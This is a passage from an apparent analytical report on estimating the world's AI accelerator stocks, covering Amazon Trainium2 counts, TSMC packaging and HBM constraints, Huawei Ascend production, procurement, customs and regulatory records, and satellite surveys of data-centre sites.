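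Epoch AI had based it on Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic. From satellite images and Amazon's statements, it estimates that about 714,000 Trainium2s were online in New Carlisle, Indiana, at the end of 2025, and 320,000 in Madison, Mississippi. To get from these 1.03 million chips to Amazon's whole fleet, it had to assume two shares:

all Trainium2s = chips at the two sites ÷ (the sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2s × Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s)

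Epoch AI's methodology now uses 70–85% for the sites' share and 60–90% for Anthropic's. The midpoints give about 1.8 million chips, and Epoch AI's simulation gives 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. A total of 2.5 million would require a combined share of 41%, slightly below the 42% that the lowest values give (0.70 × 0.60). Amazon's disclosure implies a combined share of 74%.

The error was therefore mainly in the shares. A wrong count of the chips at the sites cannot explain it. Amazon had said that New Carlisle alone had nearly 500,000 chips by October, and adding Epoch AI's lowest value for Madison, 190,000, brings the total to nearly 690,000. Dividing even that total by 41% gives 1.7 million. Timing cannot explain the error either, since it accounts for perhaps 10%.

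If the product of the two shares was 74%, neither can have been below 74%, so both must have been higher than the low ends of Epoch AI's ranges. Amazon also states that Anthropic's Claude models run on more than one million Trainium2s, which is at least 71% of the total it disclosed. Epoch AI had some evidence for the sites' share, because SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's Trainium capacity early in 2025, mostly from before the two sites opened, was about 15% of its capacity at the end of the year. Epoch AI called its figure for Anthropic's share of the whole fleet a "rough guess".

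An estimate based on plans for the sites would have been even higher. The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said Rainier had 500,000 chips and was planned to reach a million by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis' *Amazon’s AI Resurgence* forecast just under a million in the largest campus. With a million chips in New Carlisle and 320,000 in Madison, the middle shares give 2.3 million. But Amazon only sometimes uses the name Rainier for New Carlisle alone, so Jassy's million could instead be the total for both sites, which would be close to Epoch AI's count.

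An older forecast based on manufacturing was much closer. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging capacity to predict 1.1 million Trainium2s for the year. SemiAnalysis estimated that production in 2025 was about four times that in 2024, which implies roughly 275,000 chips in 2024 and 1.4 million over the two years. The packaging data would have been a reason to doubt 2.5 million, though one accurate forecast doesn't prove that such data are always better.

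The 1.4 million Trainium2s equal about 920,000 H100e. Estimates of the number of Amazon's older chips, Trainium1 and Inferentia, range from about 200,000 made in 2024, based on a SemiAnalysis chart, to about a million, based on a count by the research firm Omdia. Each of these chips has only about 30% of a Trainium2's speed, so the gap between the estimates is about 160,000 H100e. Trainium2's successor, Trainium3, became generally available in December 2025. Morgan Stanley had forecast 180,000 of them for that year, but Epoch AI leaves them out for lack of evidence.

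### From packaging wafers to chips

Large accelerators place the processor right next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because ordinary memory can't supply data fast enough. TSMC joins them with a process called CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. In its most common form, the processor and the memory sit on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with dense wiring. TSMC prints many interposers on a round wafer 300 millimetres across, so anyone who knows the size of the interposer can work out how many accelerators a wafer makes:

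chips = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × yield

Yield is the share of packages that work. TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, but many analysts estimate it. De Vries-Gao (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the electricity use of AI, combined their figures. TSMC could package about 327,400 wafers in 2024. NVIDIA used 158,000 of these, including at most 43,000 for its new Blackwell chips, and AMD used 33,000. De Vries-Gao assumed that nearly every package worked:

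- NVIDIA Hopper: 115,059 wafers × 29 ≈ 3.3 million chips
- NVIDIA Blackwell: 43,000 wafers × 7 = 301,000 chips
- AMD MI300 series: 32,774 wafers × 12 ≈ 393,000 chips

Estimates based on revenue are similar, at about 3.8 million Hoppers including the H20, 300,000 Blackwells and 425,000 AMD chips. The two methods share few inputs, so their agreement is good support for both. But the match for Blackwell is partly luck. Morgan Stanley assumed 14 Blackwells per wafer, and de Vries-Gao halved that because each chip needs two processor dies and the new version of CoWoS had yield problems. With 14 per wafer, the wafer-based count would be 602,000.

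The number of wafers is just as uncertain. JP Morgan estimated that NVIDIA used 192,000 in 2024, which would raise the Hopper count to 4.3 million. For mature CoWoS, yield matters less than the wafer count. De Vries-Gao cites a yield of more than 99% and Epoch AI uses 95–99%, so the choice of yield changes the result by 4% at most.

De Vries-Gao could not apply the method to custom chips because their makers had not disclosed the dimensions. These chips took up most of the remaining 43% of TSMC's capacity in 2023 and 2024, which was about 197,000 wafers. That many wafers would yield 2.4 million chips at 12 packages per wafer, or 5.7 million at 29.

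Epoch AI tries to close this gap by estimating each interposer's size from the processor dies and memory stacks that have to fit on it. It then calculates the number of wafers from its sales estimates and compares the result with other analysts' figures. For Google's TPUs in 2025, it gets 81,000 wafers. Global Semi Research estimated 80,000 and JP Morgan 96,000, although JP Morgan's figure covers everything Broadcom ordered and may include Meta's chips. If 81,000 wafers correspond to 2.2 million TPUs, 96,000 would make 2.6 million. Epoch AI's wafer count is not an independent check on its sales estimates because it is calculated from them.

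### Stockpiles and spare capacity

A packaging count measures production, and some chips never reach a customer or reach one much later. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA wrote off 600,000–700,000 H20s after the export ban of April 2025. Reuters reported that NVIDIA also had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of that year. Both groups had used packaging and memory but had not been installed in data centres. Epoch AI assumes that chips are normally sold about eight weeks after packaging, so much of what TSMC packages in November and December counts towards the following year's sales.

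Capacity also overstates production when some of it is idle. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used 98–99% of CoWoS capacity in the winter of 2024–2025, but only 83–86% after TSMC expanded it. Assuming they used all the capacity in the second quarter of 2025 would overstate their production by about 20%.

Memory then became the tighter limit. The four companies' share of the world's HBM, measured by value, rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. To estimate the number of chips from the memory supply, an analyst has to know which chips used the memory, since a B300 needs 288 gigabytes and an H100 only 80. Processor wafers are a much weaker guide to the number of AI chips. The four companies used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and phones and other products used most of the rest.

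Unexplained memory can reveal buyers outside this group. In the last quarter of 2024, the four companies accounted for only 64% of the HBM supply, leaving about $2.65 billion unexplained. Chinese companies were buying as much as they could before US export controls took effect on 31 December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone shipped 7 million stacks to China that month, which Epoch AI values at $1.3–1.7 billion.

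### Huawei's Ascend

Much of this memory went into Huawei's Ascend accelerators. Although Huawei sells them to other companies, Epoch AI combines other analysts' counts rather than estimating the number from revenue. The counts for 2025 differ fourfold. The US Commerce Department gave 200,000. Bernstein expected 700,000, as did the bank Mizuho, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). The highest count, 805,000, comes from SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025).

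| Estimate for 2025 | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Total | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 | 70,000–160,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | about 400,000 |
| Mizuho | – | – | 700,000 | – |
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | about 570,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |

The 910C combines two 910B processors, so the mix of the two chips affects total compute more than the number of chips does. Epoch AI's total is 14% higher than Bernstein's in number of chips and about a third higher in H100 equivalents. Bloomberg's reporting suggests fewer 910Cs, about 300,000. Epoch AI preferred SemiAnalysis's figure because it came from a far more detailed analysis than the others, which are known only from press reports.

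The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 may cover only chips made entirely in China. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. The chips that SemiAnalysis estimates for 2024 and 2025 would together require only about 2 million dies, so in principle Huawei could have made them all without any dies from SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer. Patel and colleagues reject the 200,000 figure and argue that SMIC could make over a million dies a year with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity.

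That claim is plausible even at a poor yield. A wafer has room for roughly 80 dies of the 910C's size. At Mizuho's estimated yield of 30% for the 910C, a wafer provides 24 good dies, so a million dies a year would take about 42,000 wafers. That is about 8% of SMIC's annual capacity at the 45,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues expected it to reach by the end of 2025. Having this capacity doesn't prove that SMIC made the dies for Huawei.

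Some reports count dies and others count finished chips. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites Bloomberg's figures of 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line in 2026. Each 910C takes two dies, so 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 910Cs. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculates that TSMC's 2.9 million dies are enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, or 1.85 million chips in total.

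Memory sets a stricter limit than dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. They expected this stockpile to run out by the end of 2025 and Chinese-made HBM to support only 250,000–300,000 910Cs in 2026. But SemiAnalysis's shipment estimates for 2024 and 2025 account for only about 8 million stacks, at four stacks per 910B. Failed packages and other Chinese accelerators may have used some of the remaining 5 million.

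Epoch AI has since estimated that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, which equal 880,000 H100e. It added up the chips that each source of memory could support:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs with slower memory that isn't HBM
- 430,000 910Cs with HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese-made HBM
- 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM

Half of these chips avoid the bottleneck because Huawei designed the 950PR for a different kind of memory, so a forecast based on HBM would miss them. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei itself expected 1.5 million, but the mix is uncertain, and the amount of smuggled memory is especially hard to verify.

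### MTIA, Maia and the uncounted remainder

Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips, which it develops with Broadcom. Epoch AI thinks most of them are the older MTIA 100 and 200, each with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. If Meta had 500,000 of them, each with a fifth of an H100's computing power, they would add 100,000 H100e, or 0.5% of the roughly 20 million H100e that Epoch AI had counted worldwide by the end of 2025. The new MTIA 300 could make this estimate obsolete. Microsoft has deployed some of its Maia accelerators, but too little information is public for even a rough count.

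Other companies sell accelerators that Epoch AI doesn't track. Intel aimed to sell 200,000–250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each rated about as powerful as an H100. It probably missed that target, since it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory in the middle of the year. The start-up Groq expected $500 million in revenue in 2025. Cerebras, another start-up, has a large contract with OpenAI but has published little about its shipments.

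Epoch AI believes that the chips it leaves out make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute. If its 20 million H100e are at least 90% of the total, the rest is at most 2.2 million H100e. This limit depends partly on the informal argument that people in the industry would have heard of any other company as large as AMD or Amazon in this market.

Packaging data are consistent with a remainder of about that size. In Epoch AI's quarterly data, the four big American designers used 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025. The other 13% is as much as Google used for its TPUs. Some of it was idle, and some probably went into unfinished TPUs and Trainiums, which Epoch AI doesn't count. If half of the 13% went into other companies' accelerators, and those accelerators provided as much compute per wafer as TPUs, they added 1.1 million H100e in 2025, or about a tenth of the year's sales.

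DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, forecast more than 10 million high-end accelerators for 2025. It ranked NVIDIA, Google and Amazon as the top three, with Huawei overtaking AMD for fourth place. The estimates above give the same order, with 4.5 million chips from NVIDIA, 2.2 million from Google, 1.1 million from Amazon and 800,000 from Huawei. AMD's revenue suggests it sold roughly 400,000. If the forecast was right, that leaves about a million chips for everyone else, many of which could be small, like Meta's.

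## Using procurement, customs and regulatory records

Revenue and packaging data show roughly how many accelerators a company sold or made, but rarely who received them or where they went. Contracts, project approvals, company filings, customs data and, in a few places, mandatory hardware reports can help answer both questions. These public records capture chips at different stages. An approval shows that someone plans to buy chips, a signed contract shows that someone has ordered them, and a customs entry shows that they crossed a border. An analyst who adds up figures from different stages will count some chips twice and include others that nobody bought.

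### Public contracts and tenders

Public bodies generally have to advertise large purchases. In the European Union, tenders above certain values appear in the online journal Tenders Electronic Daily. The first notice describes what the buyer wants, often with an estimated value, and a later one gives the winner and usually the price.

A buyer who wants competing offers may specify a speed instead of a number of chips. If a European notice asked for 100 petaFLOP/s on HPL, an analyst using Eagle's 39 trillion FLOP/s per chip would estimate about 2,600 H100s. If the notice gives only a price, the analyst needs to know what a whole machine costs per chip.

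El Capitan is a good reference because both its price and its chip count are public. Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025) gives the price as $600 million. Lockwood's *El Capitan* counts 44,544 MI300As, which are AMD packages that combine a processor and an accelerator. That comes to about $13,500 per chip. At Epoch AI's price of $6,000–7,500 per MI300A, the chips account for $270–330 million, only about half of the cost. The machine also has 87 cabinets, a high-speed network and two storage systems.

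The lower price is the right one to use with AMD's revenue. An analyst estimating the size of another machine from its contract needs the higher price, because the contract pays for everything.

For a machine with more expensive chips, it is better to carry over the cost of the other hardware in dollars than as a percentage. In El Capitan, the other hardware cost about $6,000–7,500 per chip. SemiAnalysis' estimate for an eight-GPU H100 server implies about $10,000 per GPU, although an H100 costs more than three times as much as an MI300A. Suppose a laboratory pays $100 million for a machine with H100s:

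- at $34,000 per GPU, including the rest of the server: about 2,900 chips
- if chips are half the cost, as in El Capitan, at $24,000 each: about 2,100 chips

The second method misses more than a quarter of the chips. Both methods overstate the number if the contract also pays for maintenance, software development or a building.

Contracts are a good source for national laboratories and universities but a very poor one for private clouds, because a hyperscaler can order 100,000 accelerators without publishing a tender. When a government rents cloud computing, the contract shows spending on a service, and the same spending can correspond to different numbers of chips. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million rents about 5,700 chips for one year or 1,140 for five. The provider owns those chips, so an estimate based on chip sales already includes them.

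### Chinese tenders and investment approvals

Many Chinese military units publish tenders too. *Silicon Twist*, a 2022 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 66,000 purchase records that military units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. It identified 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all American designs. The 97 include reprogrammable chips and other special-purpose circuits as well as GPUs, so multiplying 97 by a GPU's speed would not give a meaningful estimate of total computing power.

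The Chinese military may have bought many more chips than its public contracts show. According to Wccftech's *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel's Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army*, it also awarded close to 2,000 classified contracts between March and December 2020. CSET says the military often buys finished AI systems from universities and private companies, which buy the chips themselves. However, Wccftech also reports that the researchers could not confirm that suppliers delivered the chips listed in the public contracts.

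Later studies have used more documents, but many of these come from an earlier stage of purchasing. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) cites a CSET report on thousands of the Chinese military's requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, which show what it wanted to buy. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 military and government records and traced 374 companies involved in the purchases. In what appears to be the same set of records, the New York Times found some 500 attempts by military units to obtain NVIDIA hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. The number of attempts doesn't show how many chips the units obtained, and a unit that fails to find a supplier may publish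 the same request again.

C4ADS (2026), a report by a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, counts at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips that Chinese universities and research institutions bought between July 2025 and January 2026. The count includes only chips named in the procurement documents. The chips were worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each, which is at the top of Epoch AI's price range for Hopper chips in 2025. The sellers had bundled the chips into contracts worth millions of dollars, so a search of contract titles could easily miss them.

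Investment approvals give much larger numbers. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported on approvals, tenders and company filings for planned data centres in China's western deserts. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* recounts that local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai had approved 39 data centres in the last quarter of 2024 that were to use more than 115,000 NVIDIA chips. The companies wanted H100s and H200s, which the United States did not allow them to buy. The documents didn't explain how the companies would get the chips, and Bloomberg found no evidence that China had obtained 115,000 of them or could do so, although the Asia Business Daily headline says it has.

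A project's planned investment provides a rough check on its planned chip count. One company near Yiwu, where much of the construction was taking place, planned to invest about 5 billion yuan (roughly $700 million). That would buy at most 27,000 H100s at $26,000 each, assuming the company spent nothing on buildings or other equipment and paid no black-market premium. To buy 50,000 chips, it would need additional funding.

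Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and investigative reporting of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected cases, it estimates 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Former US officials told Bloomberg that China had about 25,000 banned NVIDIA chips, which now looks far too low.

| Source | What it counted | Number | Stage |
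|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | AI chips in public military contracts, 2020 | 97 | ordered |
| C4ADS | restricted NVIDIA chips bought by universities and institutes, July 2025 to January 2026 | at least 56 | ordered, perhaps delivered |
| Bloomberg | NVIDIA chips in approved data centres, late 2024 | over 115,000 | planned |
| Epoch AI | smuggled chips through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | delivered (estimate) |

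Tender records are therefore good evidence that particular institutions still obtain restricted chips, but they are almost useless for estimating how many chips China has. Even 100 times as many chips as C4ADS found would be less than 1% of Epoch AI's central estimate. Approvals cover enough chips to matter for such an estimate, but they record plans rather than chips obtained.

### Company filings

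Listed companies publish their capital spending, and hyperscalers' figures are large enough to matter for world totals. But capital spending also pays for land, buildings, power equipment, networks and ordinary servers. Google's was about $92 billion in 2025, of which TPUs made up an estimated $12 billion, or 13%. The accounts don't show how much went to NVIDIA.

Suppose accelerators made up half of Google's capital spending, or $46 billion. After about $12 billion for TPUs, $34 billion would remain for NVIDIA's chips, enough for 2.1 million H100e at the B200's price of $16,000 per H100e. The TPUs would add about 2.2 million H100e, providing half of the compute for about a quarter of the money. If accelerators were only 40% of capital spending and TPU spending stayed the same, the total would fall from 4.3 million to 3.8 million H100e. An analyst needs to know both the share of capital spending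 that goes to accelerators and how that money is split among types of accelerator.

Sellers' revenue sets a limit on these assumptions. NVIDIA's compute revenue was about $162 billion in fiscal 2026, so if Google spent $34 billion, it would account for about a fifth of that revenue. If four hyperscalers each spent that much, only 16% would be left for all other customers. An analyst who assigns half of capital spending to accelerators at every large company should check that the total doesn't exceed what NVIDIA sold.

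Purchase commitments, usually listed in the notes to a company's accounts, are payments the company has already promised its suppliers. They are evidence of orders and can reveal growth before it appears in capital spending. But one total may cover several years and include electricity or components as well as chips. A commitment to buy servers also becomes capital spending when the servers arrive, so adding this year's commitments to next year's capital spending would count those servers twice.

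Leases cause a similar problem. If a hyperscaler rents a cluster from a smaller cloud company, the chips may appear in the smaller company's capital spending and the rent in the hyperscaler's lease commitments. Some companies include certain leases in the capital spending they announce, while others report only cash purchases. A lease can also run for 15 years, so $15 billion of future rent may be only $1 billion a year, mostly for a building.

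Filings are most useful when a rule forces a company to disclose a specific transaction. For example, the disclosure that Meta paid Broadcom $987 million helped to isolate Google's spending on TPUs. But some of that money may have paid for products other than accelerators, in which case subtracting all of it from Broadcom's custom-chip revenue underestimates Google's share.

### Customs data

National statistics offices publish the value of imports and exports by product and partner country, usually every month. They classify goods under the Harmonized System, in which the first six digits of a product's code are the same across countries. Heading 8471 covers computers, including servers. Code 8473.30 covers computer parts, such as circuit boards, and 8542.31 covers processors sold as separate chips. None of these codes distinguishes AI accelerators from ordinary hardware, so a server with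 eight H100s can have the same code as a server with none. Some countries add digits to narrow the category.

The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* used such data in 2025. Taiwan exported $3.6 billion of GPUs to Malaysia in the first quarter of that year, nearly as much as in all of 2024. March alone accounted for almost $2 billion. How many chips this represents depends on what was in the boxes:

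- Hopper chips at $26,000 each: about 138,000 chips, or 138,000 H100e
- B200 racks at $46,500 per GPU: about 77,000 chips, or 176,000 H100e

The declared value is another source of error. It normally reflects the price in the sale that led to the shipment, but chips can change hands several times between the factory and the data centre. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, roughly a sixth of its selling price. If a shipper declared a value close to the manufacturing cost, anyone who estimated the number of chips by dividing that value by the selling price would miss most of them.

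Chips shipped through third countries can appear more than once in trade records. Suppose a Taiwanese company sends $1 billion of accelerators to Vietnam, where another company builds them into servers and exports these to Malaysia for $1.3 billion. Adding up the exports gives $2.3 billion, which counts the accelerators twice. Subtracting Vietnam's exports from its imports gives −$300 million, which is also misleading. Counting only imports into the final country avoids both errors, provided the analyst knows which country that is. If someone later sends the servers to Hong Kong under a vague description, they are still counted in Malaysia's total instead of China's.

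Data companies sell records of individual shipments for some countries. These are more precise because they can include the importer and a description of the goods. Working with the New York Times, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted NVIDIA chips. The company also shipped out similar hardware.

In its 2026 report, C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted GPUs that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each. That is about the price of one eight-GPU H100 server, so the 50 shipments probably contained around 400 GPUs. Like the tenders, they show routes but only a tiny part of the total volume.

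Records for a single importer can cover far more hardware. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware from 2022 to 2025, according to press reports that C4ADS cites. That would buy about 135,000 H100s at $34,000 each, or the equivalent of about 225,000 H100s if it were all spent on B200 racks. C4ADS writes that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China, and Megaspeed says it complies with US law. The import total doesn't show who used the chips or whether they stayed in the data centres that received them.

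Even governments can have trouble using their own customs records. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips" (The Straits Times, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). He asked the United States for a list of companies that import NVIDIA's AI chips. With that list, officials could look up each company's customs declarations and check for later exports, which is much easier than searching for accelerators among all the computers that enter the country.

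### Reporting duties

The owner of a cluster knows exactly how many chips it contains, so the most direct method is to require owners to report. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the US Commerce Department to collect information on large computing clusters and on powerful AI models with both civilian and military uses. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares For An AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports* (2024) explains that the legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the department survey the defence industry. Companies normally have to answer only after receiving a survey, but in September 2024 the department proposed to make reporting automatic every quarter.

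Sheppard Mullin's *Commerce Takes On AI* (2024) sets out the thresholds. A company would have to report a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. It would also have to report a cluster with a network faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second, without sparsity. For H100s, the cluster threshold works out as:

- at 8 bits: 10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 50,500 chips
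- at 16 bits: 10²⁰ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 chips

The threshold covered both integer and floating-point operations but didn't specify a number format, so a cluster of 70,000 H100s could be above or below it depending on the format used. Colossus, with 200,000 chips, would clearly have exceeded the threshold, while Eagle would not have. A company with 144,000 H100s split across ten separate clusters of Eagle's size would not have had to report any of them. Reports would also have covered activities planned for the next six months, so an analyst would have had to separate planned clusters from existing ones.

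President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised the proposal. In November 2026, the department introduced reporting duties for exports. The new rule requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States can receive the chips there without a licence, but only if the exporter reports the shipments every month. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report must give the product, the quantity, the total processing performance (TPP), the date, the destination, and the companies involved and their ultimate parents.

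These reports contain almost everything an analyst could want. A report of 10,000 B200s, each with a TPP of 36,000, converts directly into 22,700 H100e at a known destination. But the reports go to the Commerce Department and aren't public, and they don't cover chips that stay in the United States. They also record shipments, so they don't show when a data centre starts using the chips.

The same rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. That equals about 760 H100s at 15,832 TPP each, close to the figure of 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and is far below the threshold in the 2024 proposal. To apply the rule, exporters need information about a data centre's customers. If the data centre can't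 or won't provide it, the government will presume that the exporter knew of a prohibited use, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. These checks could create detailed records of who rents compute, but the exporters and data centres would hold them.

Malaysia is preparing a law that would require companies planning data centres to name the operators and locations and state how many GPUs they are bringing in, according to bdnews24's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The government also wants data on electricity consumption. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the requirement will cover only GPUs under US export controls and that the government expects to present a data-centre bill in 2027. A total based on these declarations would leave out Huawei's chips and any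 American chips below the control thresholds.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This threshold measures the computation used to train a model, not the hardware a company owns.

### Arguments over compulsory reporting

US officials defended the 2024 proposal on national security grounds. FedScoop's *Commerce proposes new requirements for AI developers, cloud providers* quotes the Commerce Department's Alan Estevez, who said it would help the agency understand "the capabilities and security of our most advanced AI systems". The department had run a pilot survey earlier that year and called the information "vital". Company reports would also make compute easier to measure. Epoch AI's first estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips was 1.8 times the number Amazon later disclosed, an error that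 a report from Amazon would have prevented.

Cost is a weak objection to reporting the largest clusters. At $28,000 per chip, 50,500 H100s cost about $1.4 billion, and a company that spends that much on hardware presumably keeps an inventory. Checking customers is more expensive. Holland & Knight describes the 2026 rule as a significant new burden for companies throughout the supply chain, because they have to find out who ultimately owns and controls a data centre's customers.

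Secrecy is harder to resolve. Most Malaysian operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients, according to Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research. Operators that rent out only space and power may not even know who uses the computers inside. Tan recommends a secure, confidential system for reporting to the authorities. A government could then publish national totals, as statistics offices do with business surveys. But in a country with only two or three large owners, each could subtract its own chips from the total and learn a good deal about the others' holdings.

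Reporting is also only as reliable as the checks behind it. Owners could split a cluster into parts that each fall below the threshold, which is why the 2026 rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres. False declarations are harder to prevent. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* reports that Johari acknowledged some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs legally and then smuggled them abroad. He later said he had seen no documents proving such re-exports and that investigators would examine shipping manifests and customs declarations, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*.

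Those records would show only exports that someone had declared. To find out whether the chips are still in the building, inspectors would have to count them or track each one by serial number. Without such inspections, compulsory reports would probably work well for large companies that have little reason to lie about their inventory, and badly for smuggled chips.

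## Estimating compute from data-centre sites and electricity

Outsiders can see a data centre even though they can't count the chips inside it. A site with 100,000 accelerators needs a substation, a great deal of cooling equipment and several permits. An analyst can therefore list the large sites, estimate how much power each one can supply and convert that power into a number of chips. The list matters as much as the conversion, because any site missing from it is also missing from the total.

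### Clusters found through web searches

Pilz and colleagues compiled their dataset of about 500 clusters for 2019 to 2025 mainly by searching the web. They searched for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" in consecutive 12-day windows and used a language model to extract machine names and chip counts from the results. This yielded about 2,500 possible machines from more than 20,000 websites, which the researchers checked by hand. They added machines from the TOP500, MLPerf results and reports of training runs, and two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong. After removing planned machines, doubtful reports and possible duplicates, they had 389 clusters that had started operating in the study period.

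Their estimate that the dataset covers 10–20% of the world's capacity comes from a comparison with outside figures for chips produced and bought. The gaps are very uneven:

| Chips, up to late 2024 or early 2025 | Share in the dataset |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 and H200 | 20–37% |
| NVIDIA A100 | 8–16% |
| AMD MI300 series | 18% |
| Google TPUs | under 4% |
| NVIDIA H20 | 0% |
| Meta's H100s | 43% |
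| Microsoft's H100s | 14–25% |
| Google's H100s | 5% |
| ByteDance's Hopper chips | 3% |

Buyers of merchant chips often announce their clusters, and NVIDIA and AMD like to publicise them. Google has little reason to describe the TPU clusters it builds for itself. An analyst who used the dataset to compare NVIDIA's and Google's shares of AI compute would mostly be comparing how much information is public about their chips.

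The rise in industry's share from 40% to 80% is more robust, because the dataset probably understates industry's share. Governments usually announce their machines, while companies often don't. If the dataset captured half of public capacity but only a tenth of companies' capacity, an 80–20 split in the data would mean that companies had about 95% of the total.

Country shares are more sensitive to missing clusters. At 16-bit precision, the American clusters in the dataset have 4.8 times the performance of the Chinese ones. If the dataset covered 10% of one country's capacity and 20% of the other's, the true ratio would be 2.4 or 9.6, depending on which country was better covered. Finding one more Chinese cluster as large as xAI's Colossus would raise China's share of the dataset from about 16% to 28%. China's share reached about 40% at the start of 2022 before falling, and Pilz and colleagues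 don't know whether that peak was real or an artefact of low coverage.

Changes in coverage also distort growth rates. Chinese capacity in the dataset grew 3.5-fold in 2024, while the market research firm IDC's total for Chinese 16-bit capacity grew 1.7-fold. The difference arose because the dataset's coverage doubled from 10% to 20% of IDC's total. In the three years before, the dataset understated growth, showing a fourfold increase compared with IDC's 5.6-fold.

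Missing clusters have less effect on estimates of growth in the largest machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that the performance of leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year, using only the 57 machines that were among the world's top ten when they started up. Leaving out hundreds of small clusters would not affect that figure, but leaving out leading ones would. The dataset has a plausible match for only about half of the 25 largest known training runs. Its start dates are also somewhat late, since owners often announce a machine weeks or months after switching it on. A constant delay would shift the trend line without changing the estimated growth rate.

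The maintained version of the list, *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues), has a broader name because many of its machines also do work unrelated to AI. Its public file hides the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their values to one significant figure. A cluster with 15,000 chips can appear with 20,000, so a Chinese total added up from the individual entries may be inaccurate.

### Finding large sites from the air

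Epoch AI began a survey of the largest data centres in November 2025. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presented the original version, which covered 13 American sites. The researchers start from news reports, company announcements and other databases, then look for the site in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched the design of Amazon's data centres in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, they also found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

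A data centre can look like a warehouse from above, so Epoch AI identifies AI sites by a combination of cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites show when builders clear the land and finish the roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

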